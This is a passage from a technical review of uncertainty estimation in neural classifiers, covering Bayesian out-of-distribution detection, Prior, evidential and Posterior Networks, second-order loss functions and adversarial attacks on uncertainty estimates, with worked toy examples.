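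Li and colleagues also trained a linear layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, using the features that ResNet-18, an image network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, computes just before its output. They put a prior on this layer's weights and approximated the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak (the Laplace approximation). As they added training data, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was close to that of a single network with the most probable weights.

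This result is expected because the network underneath is frozen. The only uncertain parameters are the roughly 1,500 weights of one linear layer, and enough images of airplanes, dogs and trucks will determine them. Small models are enough to show that a whole network may or may not collapse in the same way.

### Three small models

Let the first model be f(x) = w·x, with a single unknown weight w. Its prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation is f(x) plus noise of variance 1. After observations at x₁, …, xₙ, the variance of the prediction at a new input x is

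Var f(x) = x² / (1 + Σ xᵢ²)

Every observation away from zero adds to the sum, so the variance goes to zero at every x, however far from the data. Under this model, if the slope is known exactly near the origin, it is known everywhere.

The second model has one more weight, f(x) = w·x + v·max(0, x − 5), with the same prior on v. The new term is zero up to x = 5 and rises from there, like a hidden unit in a ReLU network. If all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1, v has no effect on f at any of them, so its posterior stays equal to its prior however many examples there are. Beyond x = 5, this adds (x − 5)² to the variance of the prediction.

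The third model is a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on functions by fixing how strongly the values at any two inputs are correlated. With the squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 1, the correlation is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2)

so close inputs have nearly the same value and inputs several units apart have almost nothing to do with each other. The variance at x is

Var f(x) = 1 − kᵀ(K + I)⁻¹k

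where k lists the correlations between x and the training inputs, K holds those among the training inputs, and the identity matrix I stands for noise of variance 1.

The table gives the standard deviation of each model's prediction when the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Training examples | w·x, at x = 1 | w·x, at x = 10 | With the extra unit, at x = 10 | Gaussian process, at x = 10 |
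|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The one-weight model behaves as Li and colleagues describe, but the other two remain uncertain at x = 10. The Gaussian process remains uncertain because no training input is near that point. With n examples, its variance there falls from the prior value of 1 by at most n·e⁻⁸¹, so halving it would take at least 7 × 10³⁴ examples.

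Strictly speaking, though, the Gaussian process example supports Li and colleagues. Functions drawn from this prior are so smooth that knowing one exactly on any interval determines it everywhere. If the examples fill the interval from −1 to 1 ever more densely, the variance at x = 10 also goes to zero. The usual statement that a Gaussian process returns to its prior variance far from the data holds for any finite training set, provided the input is far enough away. No real training set comes near the limit of unlimited data, but the argument is about that limit. The second model is a cleaner counterexample because v stays unknown even with unlimited data.

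The collapse therefore depends on the family of functions that the modeller allows, and Bayesian inference alone doesn't imply it. A small variance can also still be useful. In the one-weight model, the standard deviation at x = 10 is always ten times the one at x = 1. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector that used this variance would do equally well with thirty examples and with three million. In a linear model with several inputs and a constant term, the ranking approaches a sensible one as the data grow, the ranking by Mahalanobis distance (the distance from the centre of the training data, measured in units of their spread in each direction). The ranking disappears only at the limit itself, where every variance is exactly zero.

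The score that Li and colleagues plot explains why detection got worse in the Laplace experiment. It is the highest class probability after averaging over the plausible weights, so it reflects both class overlap and uncertainty about the weights. More data reduces only the uncertainty about the weights, and with enough data the score reflects class overlap alone. The experiment is good evidence that Bayesian averaging eventually adds nothing to this score, but weaker evidence against a score that isolates the uncertainty about the weights.

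Uncertainty due to an unfamiliar input is harder to isolate in a classifier than in regression. Take a two-class model in which the first class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and suppose that the data have narrowed w down to 1 ± 0.1. The mutual information between the label and w is about 0.001 nats at a familiar input, x = 1, and about 0.00004 nats at a distant one, x = 10. It is lower at x = 10 because nearly every plausible w gives the first class a probability above 99.9% there, even though the product wx is much more uncertain. Most of this literature uses mutual information to measure model uncertainty, which is therefore lower for the distant input than for the familiar one, even with a finite amount of data.

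### What the prior decides

Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, reach a similar conclusion without unlimited data. Suppose a modeller allows only two hypotheses, g and h, which give different answers at every input, and the data come from g. Once the data have ruled out h, no model uncertainty is left, even outside the training region. Disagreement between hypotheses can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if the remaining hypotheses agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which Bayes' rule does not guarantee.

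The squared-exponential kernel does ensure it, and Henning and colleagues explain why. Its prior variance is the same at every input. The formula for model uncertainty subtracts from this constant a weighted sum of the correlations with the training points, and each point contributes only in its own neighbourhood. This sum closely resembles a kernel density estimate, a standard estimate of how densely the data cover each region. For this prior, model uncertainty is therefore roughly a constant minus the input density.

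The priors used with neural networks are usually independent normal distributions over the weights, chosen for convenience. An infinitely wide network with suitably scaled random weights is also a Gaussian process, with a kernel that depends on the architecture. Henning and colleagues could therefore carry out exact Bayesian inference and rule out approximation error as an explanation for their results. They treated classification as regression, with the labels as numbers. In one test, 50 training points lay on two concentric rings in a plane. With the squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty rose in the hole in the middle and in the gap between the rings. With the ReLU kernel it did not, so a point in the middle of the hole would not have been flagged as unfamiliar.

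The ReLU kernel lacks both useful properties. Its prior variance depends on how far the input is from the origin, so some regions are more certain than others before any data arrive. Its values also don't track the distance between two inputs, so the comparison with density estimation fails. Henning and colleagues found similar results for finite networks when they sampled the weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate simulation method. Even exact inference therefore doesn't provide the guarantee that Malinin and Gales found missing in Bayesian methods.

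D'Angelo and Henning (2021) extended this work in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. By changing only the scale of the prior on the weights, they obtained two networks with the same architecture that both fitted the data well but had very different uncertainty away from the data. When they replaced the ReLU with a cosine, the kernel was close to the squared-exponential one and the uncertainty again followed the data. They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images per pair. Uncertainty was much higher for one test digit than for one picture of clothing. They picked these two images as extreme cases, so the comparison shows that such reversals happen, but not that they are common.

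D'Angelo and Henning's most interesting example uses data with a known periodic pattern. A modeller can use the squared-exponential kernel and ignore the pattern, or use a kernel that puts all its weight on periodic functions. The periodic kernel predicted held-out data better, with a mean squared error of 0.014 against 0.029, although results varied widely between runs. It also left much less uncertainty outside the training region, which makes it a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict. One can also read the example as a defence of the Bayesian, because if the pattern does repeat outside the training region, the periodic model's low uncertainty there is justified and it would be a mistake to flag those inputs.

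None of this contradicts Malinin, who had already said that success depends on the prior. His thesis also reports a failure, in which he trained ten small ReLU networks on three well-separated clouds of points and every measure of the ensemble's uncertainty was low in regions that had no data but were far from the class boundaries. This may be because, as in the two-class calculation above, networks can disagree about how steeply the evidence rises and still all give the same confident answer.

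Another option is to choose a better prior for the weights. D'Angelo and Henning discuss the Ridgelet prior, which makes a network behave like a chosen Gaussian process on a set of inputs that the modeller must specify beforehand. They note that this is close to training on unfamiliar data. In both cases, somebody has to decide in advance which inputs outside the training data the classifier should be unsure about.

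### What authors call the third source

In Malinin's 2019 thesis, "knowledge uncertainty" excludes sparse regions inside the training domain. The thesis counts an input as out of distribution if its density under the training distribution falls below some threshold. Such an input may show a new variation of a known class or a new class. By November of the same year, *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) had widened the term to include inputs from sparsely covered parts of the training domain. An odd but genuine 7 therefore causes knowledge uncertainty only under the later definition.

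The method in that paper shows how little separates the second and third terms in practice. Malinin and colleagues trained 100 ordinary networks, then trained one Prior Network to reproduce the whole spread of their predictions. The three-way split counts the disagreement between the 100 networks, I[y;θ], as model uncertainty. If the Prior Network reproduces that spread, its Dirichlet contains the same amount of disagreement, but the split counts it as distributional uncertainty, even though the input and the data are the same. Malinin and colleagues avoid the problem by calling it knowledge uncertainty in both cases.

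On a toy problem with three spiral arms, one per class, the single network matched the ensemble near the training data but had patches of low knowledge uncertainty far from the data. Malinin and colleagues fixed this by adding a ring of distant inputs to the training set, with the ensemble's predictions as targets. A single network trained to copy an ensemble doesn't automatically behave like it outside the domain, so the method again needed unfamiliar inputs for training.

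More recent surveys of the subject also use "epistemic" as the broad category. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources:

- approximation error, because the chosen family of models may not contain the true label probabilities;
- estimation bias, a systematic error that finite data and regularisation introduce;
- data uncertainty, because another training set would have produced another classifier;
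- procedural uncertainty, because another random initialisation would have done so too;
- distributional uncertainty, a shift between the training data and the test data.

"Data uncertainty" on this list is unrelated to overlapping classes, and Jiménez and colleagues use "model uncertainty" for the first two items together, both of which are forms of bias. Their main argument, that existing methods capture only part of epistemic uncertainty, is based on the first four sources. They list and define distributional uncertainty but say little else about it.

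Haußmann and colleagues, writing for physicists, list domain shift as the last of four epistemic components. They call it epistemic because it is uncertainty about whether the model is operating where its training data are informative. But they also say that more data from the original domain will not remove it, and that doing so typically takes new data, recalibration or outside knowledge. In their account, uncertainty about the parameters does vanish with enough data if the model is well specified. Their taxonomy therefore classes unfamiliarity as epistemic but keeps it separate from parameter uncertainty. The unlimited-data argument doesn't count against this taxonomy, because it concerns only the parameters.

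Both taxonomies describe the shift by comparing the rule for assigning labels, p(y|x), in the training domain with the rule in the test domain. This comparison fits poorly with the idea of an unfamiliar input. Under a pure covariate shift only the inputs change, so the distance between the rules is zero, however strange the inputs look. The rule can also change while the inputs look ordinary. Malinin gives the example of predicting how many calories somebody has burned from their pulse, blood pressure and walking distance. The same readings go with a different answer for people with a different metabolism, and he points out that a model which sees only the inputs cannot detect such a shift.

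### What remains once the names are settled

Most of the authors above count unfamiliarity as "epistemic" uncertainty, but this is a choice of terminology and doesn't change how any classifier behaves. Whether a posterior over parameters responds to unfamiliar inputs depends on the prior and the architecture. The squared-exponential Gaussian process responds, the one-weight classifier responds in the wrong direction, and the infinite ReLU network responds in some places but not in others.

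A well-chosen prior could, in principle, make a third term unnecessary for unfamiliar inputs that still have one of the known labels. Suppose the one-weight model has become certain about x = 10. If the straight line really continues that far, the prediction is right and no further term is needed. If the line bends at x = 5, the model is certain but wrong, and the posterior doesn't reflect the error because no bent line was among the candidates. D'Angelo and Henning exclude such cases by assuming that the family of models contains the truth. But a modeller who suspects a bend can add the second weight, v, and the doubt then becomes ordinary model uncertainty. The Bayesian objection therefore succeeds for these inputs, because any doubt about how labels behave outside the data can become model uncertainty if the modeller includes it in the prior.

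The lorry is a harder case. Every function in the digit classifier's posterior assigns probabilities to ten digits. If the functions' predictions for the lorry differ, a detector will flag it, but they differ over which digit it is, a question with no right answer. If the predictions match, the lorry passes as a digit. None of these functions describes whether the picture shows a digit at all, so no posterior over them can represent doubt about that. Unlimited digit images could show exactly what digits look like and so remove any doubt about the lorry, but that knowledge is about the distribution of the images, p(x), and a classifier learns only p(y|x). The knowledge has to be added separately, for example as an extra class, as training outliers, or as an estimate of the input density, which a 2026 proposal uses for its "domain uncertainty".

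This supports Malinin and Gales's claim that something besides a posterior over labelling functions is needed, but it doesn't favour their formula over others. The middle layer of a Prior Network remains even with unlimited training data, because the target for outliers stays flat however many digits the network is trained on. But that layer is also a distribution over the probabilities of the ten known digits. Given the lorry, a perfectly working Prior Network assigns equal plausibility to every mixture of the ten digits, although the correct probability of each digit is zero.

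## Learning a Dirichlet without unfamiliar examples: evidential and posterior networks

A Prior Network learns what counts as unfamiliar from outliers chosen for its training. Two other families of networks also output a Dirichlet but train only on familiar, labelled data. Evidential networks output an amount of evidence for each class, which should be small for an unfamiliar input. Posterior Networks estimate how densely the training data cover the region around an input. In both families, as in the original proposal, labels determine only the mean of the Dirichlet, so something else has to determine its precision.

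### Evidence for each class

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) replaces the softmax with a layer that outputs a number eₖ ≥ 0 for each class, the evidence for that class. The Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1, so the Dirichlet is flat if the evidence is zero for every class. The belief in class k is eₖ/α₀ and the remaining uncertainty is u = K/α₀, where K is the number of classes and α₀ is the precision. The beliefs and u add up to one. For example, with ten classes, 40 units of evidence for the first class and none for the others give Dir(41, 1, …, 1), which has a precision of 50, a belief of 0.8 in the first class and an uncertainty of 0.2.

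The training loss has two parts. The first is the average squared error between the true label and class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. The second penalizes evidence for incorrect classes. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Dirichlet without the correct class's evidence to the flat Dirichlet. The weight of this penalty rises from zero to one over the first ten passes through the data, so that the network doesn't settle too early on assigning no evidence to hard examples.

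This loss doesn't address unfamiliar inputs. Sensoy and colleagues think of evidence as coming from learned patterns, such as the large circle that suggests a 0, so an input with none of these patterns should produce little evidence. This is plausible, but the training doesn't enforce it.

The penalty also has a side effect where classes overlap. Take two classes, the full penalty and unlimited training data. If a certain kind of input always has the first label, more evidence for the first class always lowers the loss, so the best amount is infinite. If the labels are mixed, evidence for either class is misplaced some of the time. Minimising the loss gives:

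| Labels for this kind of input | Best Dirichlet | Total evidence | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first class | no finite optimum | unlimited | approaches 0 |
| First class 90% of the time | Dir(5.4, 1) | 4.4 | 0.31 |
| Each class half of the time | Dir(1.12, 1.12) | 0.24 | 0.89 |

A million flips of a fair coin would therefore leave the network close to the state that represents total ignorance. Sensoy and colleagues intend something like this, since they want the evidence to shrink to zero for an example that the network can't classify correctly. But then u rises for class overlap as well as for unfamiliar inputs, two cases that Malinin and Gales wanted to distinguish.

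The experiments don't test for this. One evidential network was trained on the MNIST digits and tested on letters, and another was trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested on the other five. In both cases the entropy of the network's predictions was much closer to the maximum than for dropout, an ensemble or several Bayesian networks. To make the comparison fair, Sensoy and colleagues evaluated every method on the entropy of its predicted probabilities, which can't separate the sources even in principle. The curves also cover only the unfamiliar images, so a network that was unsure about everything would have done well too. The evidential networks had learned their tasks, though, with an accuracy of 99.3% on the digits and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes, where an ordinary network reached 76% and dropout 84%.

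### Counting the examples nearby

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) adapts the textbook method for learning the bias of a die. That method starts with a flat Dirichlet and adds one to a face's parameter each time the face comes up, so the precision grows by N after N rolls. A classifier rarely sees the same input twice, so *Posterior Network* replaces the count with an estimate of how many training examples of each class lie near the input.

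An encoder network first turns the input x into a short list of features z. For each class c, a normalising flow (a network that represents a flexible probability density) then estimates the density p(z|c) of that class's features. The parameters of the Dirichlet are

α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z|c)

where N_c is the number of training examples in class c, and the 1 is the prior count. Suppose there are three classes with 1,000 training examples each. The densities below are made up, but the rest follows from the formula.

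| | Clear case | Overlapping classes | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densities under the three classes | 0.2, 0.001, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.00001 each |
| Pseudo-counts | 200, 1, 0 | 100, 100, 0 | 0.01 each |
| Updated Dirichlet | Dir(201, 2, 1) | Dir(101, 101, 1) | Dir(1.01, 1.01, 1.01) |
| Precision | 204 | 203 | 3.03 |
| Highest class probability | 98.5% | 49.8% | 33.3% |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.660 |

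This is the pattern that Malinin and Gales asked for, and training needs no outliers to produce it. A density has to integrate to one, so if it is high around the training features, it must be low almost everywhere else. Charpentier and colleagues describe this as a budget of N units of certainty that the network must distribute over the feature space. The design also includes some information about what the inputs themselves look like, which a posterior over labelling functions lacks in the case of the lorry.

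The budget applies to the features, though, not the images. If an encoder maps a lorry to the same region as the 3s, the lorry gets the precision of a 3. The pseudo-count also isn't really a count, because density is measured per unit of volume and so depends on the scale of the features. If the encoder had six features and halved them all, every density would rise by a factor of 64, and the clear case would go from 200 pseudo-examples to 12,800 with no new images. And if the density is tiny but not zero, the pseudo-count will still become large with enough data. With a million examples per class and the same densities, the unfamiliar input in the table would have a pseudo-count of ten for each class. It would still rank far below the clear case, which would have 200,000.

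For the main comparison, Charpentier and colleagues trained Posterior Networks on MNIST digits without outliers. They trained Prior Networks with the reverse loss, using either uniform noise or pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) as outliers. The detector is the precision of the Dirichlet, scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, a ranking measure for which 100 is again perfect.

| Unfamiliar images | Prior Network, noise outliers | Prior Network, clothing outliers | Posterior Network |
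|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 53.8 | 78.1 | 94.6 |
| Clothing | 72.2 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Japanese characters, pixel values up to 255 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 100.0 |
| Clothing, pixel values up to 255 | 9.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

In the last two rows, the pixel values run up to 255, but the networks were trained on values up to 1. The Prior Networks mostly became more confident on these inputs, even though such large values ought to be easy to detect. The Posterior Network's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs seems to come from its density estimate. On a tabular dataset of electric motor readings, its detection score was 88.7 with the flow that estimates density and 31.2 without it.

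The comparison on photographs is less convincing. With the VGG16 architecture, the Posterior Network scored 77.7 for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers and the reverse-loss Prior Network 49.4. But that Prior Network classified only 64.8% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Malinin and Gales's had classified 92.5% correctly. Charpentier and colleagues had good reason not to train on the kind of image they would test on, but the noise they used instead is a very poor substitute, so the result is little evidence of how a Prior Network would do with sensible outliers. Their own network also did slightly better with its highest class probability (80.2) than with its precision, so the precision was no more useful than the class probabilities on this task.

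### What a coin can teach

Both methods learn the precision by minimising a loss on labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, asked whether this can work even in the easiest case, where the network sees the same input repeatedly and the task is to learn the bias of a coin. They required that the reported uncertainty never rise on average as the tosses accumulate, and that it fall at some point. They also required that, with unlimited tosses, all the weight end up on the true bias.

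Their first theorem covers losses that average an ordinary loss over the second-order distribution. Suppose a coin has landed heads seven times in ten. A Bayesian who started from a flat prior would now hold Dir(8,4), under which the mean probability of heads is two thirds. Its average log loss on the ten tosses is 0.655 nats per toss. Putting all the weight on two thirds lowers the loss to 0.613, and putting it on 0.7 gives the minimum, 0.611. The drop from 0.655 to 0.613 is an instance of Jensen's inequality: for a convex loss, the loss of the average prediction is never greater than the average of the losses. Replacing any second-order distribution with a point mass at its mean therefore never raises the loss, so a point mass is optimal whether the coin has been tossed ten times or once. The theorem relies only on this inequality, which both log loss and squared error satisfy.

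The usual remedy is to add a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the flat distribution. Two more theorems say that if λ is too large the distribution never closes in on the true bias, and that if it is too small the learner is certain from the start. They leave open whether some λ in between might work. For the log loss one can settle this by solving the problem exactly. If h is the observed share of heads, the distribution that minimises the penalised loss is

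Dir(1 + h/λ, 1 + (1 − h)/λ)

The number of tosses doesn't appear in it. A Bayesian with a flat prior would have the posterior Dir(1 + Nh, 1 + N(1 − h)) after N tosses, so the loss gives the posterior of a Bayesian who has seen 1/λ tosses, however many there really were. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimated bias for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

| Tosses | Bayesian | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.00001 | No penalty |
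|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.045 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.045 | 0.0014 | 0 |

No fixed λ works, because the loss adds the penalty once for every toss. In Bayesian inference the prior counts once for the whole data set, so its influence fades as data arrive. Setting λ to 1/N would fix this for the coin. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ shrink with the sample size, but object that someone outside the learner would then control the learner's uncertainty. This objection seems too strong for a coin, since 1/N is the right answer. It is stronger for a classifier, where the relevant N is the number of training examples that bear on this input, and nobody knows that number. The pseudo-counts of a Posterior Network are an attempt to estimate it.

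The simulations that accompany the theorems support them less well than they seem to. With λ = 10, the reported entropy falls from 9.68 bits after 100 tosses to 4.87 after 100,000, where a flat distribution would have 9.97. Applying the penalty to every toss would have kept the entropy near 9.97 throughout. Applying it once to the whole data set gives 4.87, so the simulation probably did that. If so, the distribution after 100,000 tosses, which Bengs and colleagues describe as still far from a point mass, has a standard deviation of 0.007, and the simulated learner behaves much like a Bayesian one.

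### Could a better loss exist?

These theorems concern particular losses, so a better one might still exist. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023), the same researchers argue that no reasonable loss will work. They borrow a standard from weather forecasting. A loss is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe, and strictly proper if they always expect to do worse by doing so. The log loss is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities, so minimising it teaches a classifier the label probabilities.

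For second-order distributions, a short argument rules out strictly proper losses altogether. Imagine one forecaster who is sure that a coin is fair and another who thinks that every bias is equally likely. Both expect heads with probability one half. The expected loss of any report is

½ · loss(report, heads) + ½ · loss(report, tails)

and this is the same for both of them. Whatever report is best for one is therefore best for the other, although they believe different things. The argument works for any loss that compares a report with one label at a time, because the expected loss depends on the forecaster's belief only through its mean. It is the same obstacle as the bag of fair dice and the mixed bag, which single rolls can't tell apart.

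The paper's theorem is also meant to rule out losses that are proper but not strictly proper, if they meet either of two conditions. One condition is that the loss is nearly continuous and that a report has a lower loss exactly when it gives the observed label a higher mean probability. This part of the theorem appears to be wrong in the January 2023 version. With two classes, the squared error of the report's mean meets the condition, and truthful reporting minimises it. Every other report with the same mean also minimises it, so this loss is useless for teaching the precision. The practical conclusion therefore stands, but it depends on the lack of a strictly proper loss.

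The other condition covers losses that favour flat reports too strongly, including those with a large penalty. With two classes, it means some report has a lower loss than another whichever label occurs, so nobody would make the second report, even if it matched their beliefs.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over label probabilities, has to be Bayesian and needs a prior. Fitting one in the ordinary way requires a sample of label probabilities, and the data contain only labels. Repeated labels would help a little. With two classes and two independent labels per image, the labels would agree half of the time if both classes were equally likely for every image, and two thirds of the time if each image's probability for one class were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. But most training sets have one label per image.

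### Retraining as a yardstick

If the data contain no correct second-order distribution, a network's output has to be compared with something else. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "reference distribution" obtained by retraining. One draws many training sets of the same size from the same source and trains an ordinary classifier on each. The spread of their predictions for a given input is the reference distribution. An evidential network trained on one of these sets should ideally output something close to it.

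They tried this on a problem with one input and two classes, where the probability of the first class is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). The training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, and the test inputs between 0 and 1, so half of the test range is unfamiliar. They drew 100 training sets to build the reference, with 100, 500 or 1,000 examples in each. Ordinary and evidential networks shared the same architecture of two hidden layers with 32 units each. The results depended on the loss:

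- Averaging the loss over the Dirichlet, with no penalty, gave almost a point mass, as the theorem predicts. In 40 further runs on one training set, the Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.
- Taking the loss of the average prediction gave very different Dirichlets from run to run, because that loss depends only on the mean.
- Adding an entropy penalty steadied the training and widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all in the region without data. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.5 made little difference to the distance.

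Jürgens and colleagues explain the last result by rewriting the penalty as a constraint. The weight λ fixes the total uncertainty over all the training inputs, an "uncertainty budget", and this total is not set to match the spread one would get by retraining. Their theorem is rather weak. It shows only that for every source of data there is some λ and some input at which the network's distribution differs from the reference, which doesn't rule out a λ that comes close everywhere. The experiment is better evidence, though it uses a very small problem.

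The reference distribution also measures only model uncertainty, which Malinin and Gales had set aside. If 100 retrained digit classifiers all classified the lorry as a 3, the reference distribution would be narrow, and a network that flagged the lorry would count as unfaithful. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference isn't necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty. But the test does refute the claim that the Dirichlet from one training run can capture the variability that an ensemble measures by training many networks.

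### The fixed target

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that many of these methods are variants of one. The loss of the Posterior Network turns out to be equivalent to the reverse loss that Malinin and Gales introduced in 2019, without the outliers. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the optimal output at an input x is

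Dir(1 + p(1|x)/λ, …, 1 + p(K|x)/λ)

where p(k|x) is the true probability of class k. This is the coin formula again, with the true probabilities in place of the observed frequencies. (They point out that the 2022 proofs wrongly give a point mass an entropy of zero, when its differential entropy is minus infinity. With any positive λ, therefore, an exact point mass is never optimal, although a tiny λ comes very close to one.)

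The precision in this formula is K + 1/λ at every familiar input, regardless of how much the classes overlap there or how much data there is. For the Posterior Network, Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001. With ten classes, the loss then pulls the precision at every training image towards 100,010, as if the network had seen 100,000 labels for that image, which is more than the 60,000 images in all of CIFAR-10. The budget of certainty doesn't prevent this, because the encoder can raise the density at the training images by squeezing each class into a smaller volume.

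When Shen and colleagues trained such networks on real data sets of different sizes, accuracy rose with more data, but the average mutual information on test data barely changed. The estimate of data uncertainty also depended on λ, although class overlap is a property of the data. For a fair coin, the true value is 0.693 nats, but under the formula the optimal Dirichlet gives 0.688 with λ = 0.01 and 0.553 with λ = 1.

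Neither this result nor the 2022 theorems applies exactly to the original evidential network. Both analyses use a simplified penalty that covers the evidence for all the classes, while Sensoy and colleagues exempt the correct class, so their loss has no finite optimum for a clear case and an optimum of nearly zero evidence for a fair coin. Their loss still shares the common fault, because its optimum depends on the mix of labels and the penalty, not on the number of examples.

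To explain how networks with such arbitrary uncertainties can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, Shen and colleagues compare them to a detector that uses no Dirichlet. An ordinary classifier can learn to make the sum of its exponentiated logits large for familiar images and small for outliers, and the sum then serves as the detection score. A Prior Network does almost the same with its precision. Consistent with this, detection on CIFAR-10 always improved as they reduced λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which only raises the target precision for familiar images. The comparison fits networks trained without outliers less well, because their loss never pushes the sum down for unfamiliar inputs.

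Outlier training and density estimates also brought no clear benefit in their experiments. Networks with either one detected unfamiliar images about as well as a plain evidential network. Outlier training was sensitive to the architecture, and the density estimates could fail even with a moderate number of features. These results conflict with the large advantage that Charpentier and colleagues found for density estimates, and suggest that much of that advantage came from comparing them with weak methods.

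### Attacks on the uncertainty

Researchers have also tested these networks on deliberately altered inputs. Sensoy and colleagues attacked their digit network with the fast gradient sign method, which changes all the pixels in one step in the direction that most increases the loss. The network made mistakes but was very uncertain about them, which the team counted as a success.

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, used a stronger attack that takes many small steps. They tested four kinds of Dirichlet network: Posterior Networks, Prior Networks with the reverse loss, evidential networks, and single networks that imitate an ensemble. The table shows how well low differential entropy identified correct predictions on CIFAR-10, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. The radius is the largest change the attacker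 may make to the image.

| Attack radius | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior Network | 98.7 | 56.2 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Prior Network | 92.9 | 60.5 | 37.6 | 24.9 |
| Evidential network | 97.9 | 57.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Distilled ensemble | 97.6 | 78.3 | 18.1 | 0.8 |

These numbers exaggerate the failure of the uncertainty estimates. They make sense only if correct predictions count as the positive cases. A random score would then get an area equal to the share of correct predictions, which the attack drives towards zero. A more direct test is whether the uncertainty distinguishes attacked images from untouched ones. None of the four networks did this reliably, even for large changes. In one example, altered versions of a frog picture were classified as a deer or a bird, with a precision at least as high as for the original. The Posterior Network and the distilled ensemble detected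 the weaker one-step attack more easily, so the earlier success against such attacks is little evidence of success against stronger ones.

The attacker in these tests was trying only to change the label. Kopetzki and colleagues also designed attacks on the uncertainty, which made networks confident about unfamiliar inputs and unsure about familiar ones. These attacks count against reading the precision as an amount of evidence, because a change that adds no information about what the picture shows can still raise the precision by thousands of units. They don't bear on whether distributional uncertainty is a sound concept, and ordinary classifiers are just as easy to fool.

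### Ranking without measuring

A natural reply is that most users need the numbers just to rank inputs. To refer the strangest tenth of inputs to a human, for example, a system can simply give strange inputs a lower precision than ordinary ones. Jürgens and colleagues themselves note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a relative score, which probably explains why evidential networks do well at it. They hypothesize that the scores are in effect estimates of density in the feature space.

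The reply works for detection to the extent that the experiments support it, but the theory gives no reason to expect a good ranking. At the optimum, every familiar input has the same precision, and the loss doesn't determine the precision at unfamiliar inputs. A useful ranking must therefore come from how the network happens to generalise, or from a density estimate built into its design. The reply doesn't help with active learning either, because the optimal precision is the same for an input with three labelled neighbours as for one with three thousand, so it can't show where more labels are needed.

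Shen and colleagues propose bringing model uncertainty back by training many ordinary classifiers on different random subsets of the data, then training one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions, as Malinin had already done with an ensemble. These predictions give the Dirichlet network a sample of label probabilities for each input, which a single label can't provide. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the distilled networks were among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and at picking out mistakes, with the clearest lead on CIFAR-100, and their uncertainty did shrink as the training set grew. Training so many models takes extra computation. The method also assumes that the classifiers agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, which, as the small Bayesian models showed, depends on the prior and the architecture.

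Work on evidential networks has continued despite the criticism. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) and *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) both cite the "mirage" paper and develop the approach further. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the criticism, acknowledging that its training won't in theory settle on an appropriate shape for the second-order distribution. It uses the method as a heuristic, with an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distributions from collapsing to points. The model's final certainty therefore depends partly on when training is stopped.

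## Unfamiliar images that a classifier labels with confidence

Training teaches a classifier to tell the known classes apart, but gives it no reason to learn what separates those classes from everything else. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this with a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. Once it classified 95% of test images correctly, they gave it images of dogs. The dogs' last-layer features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

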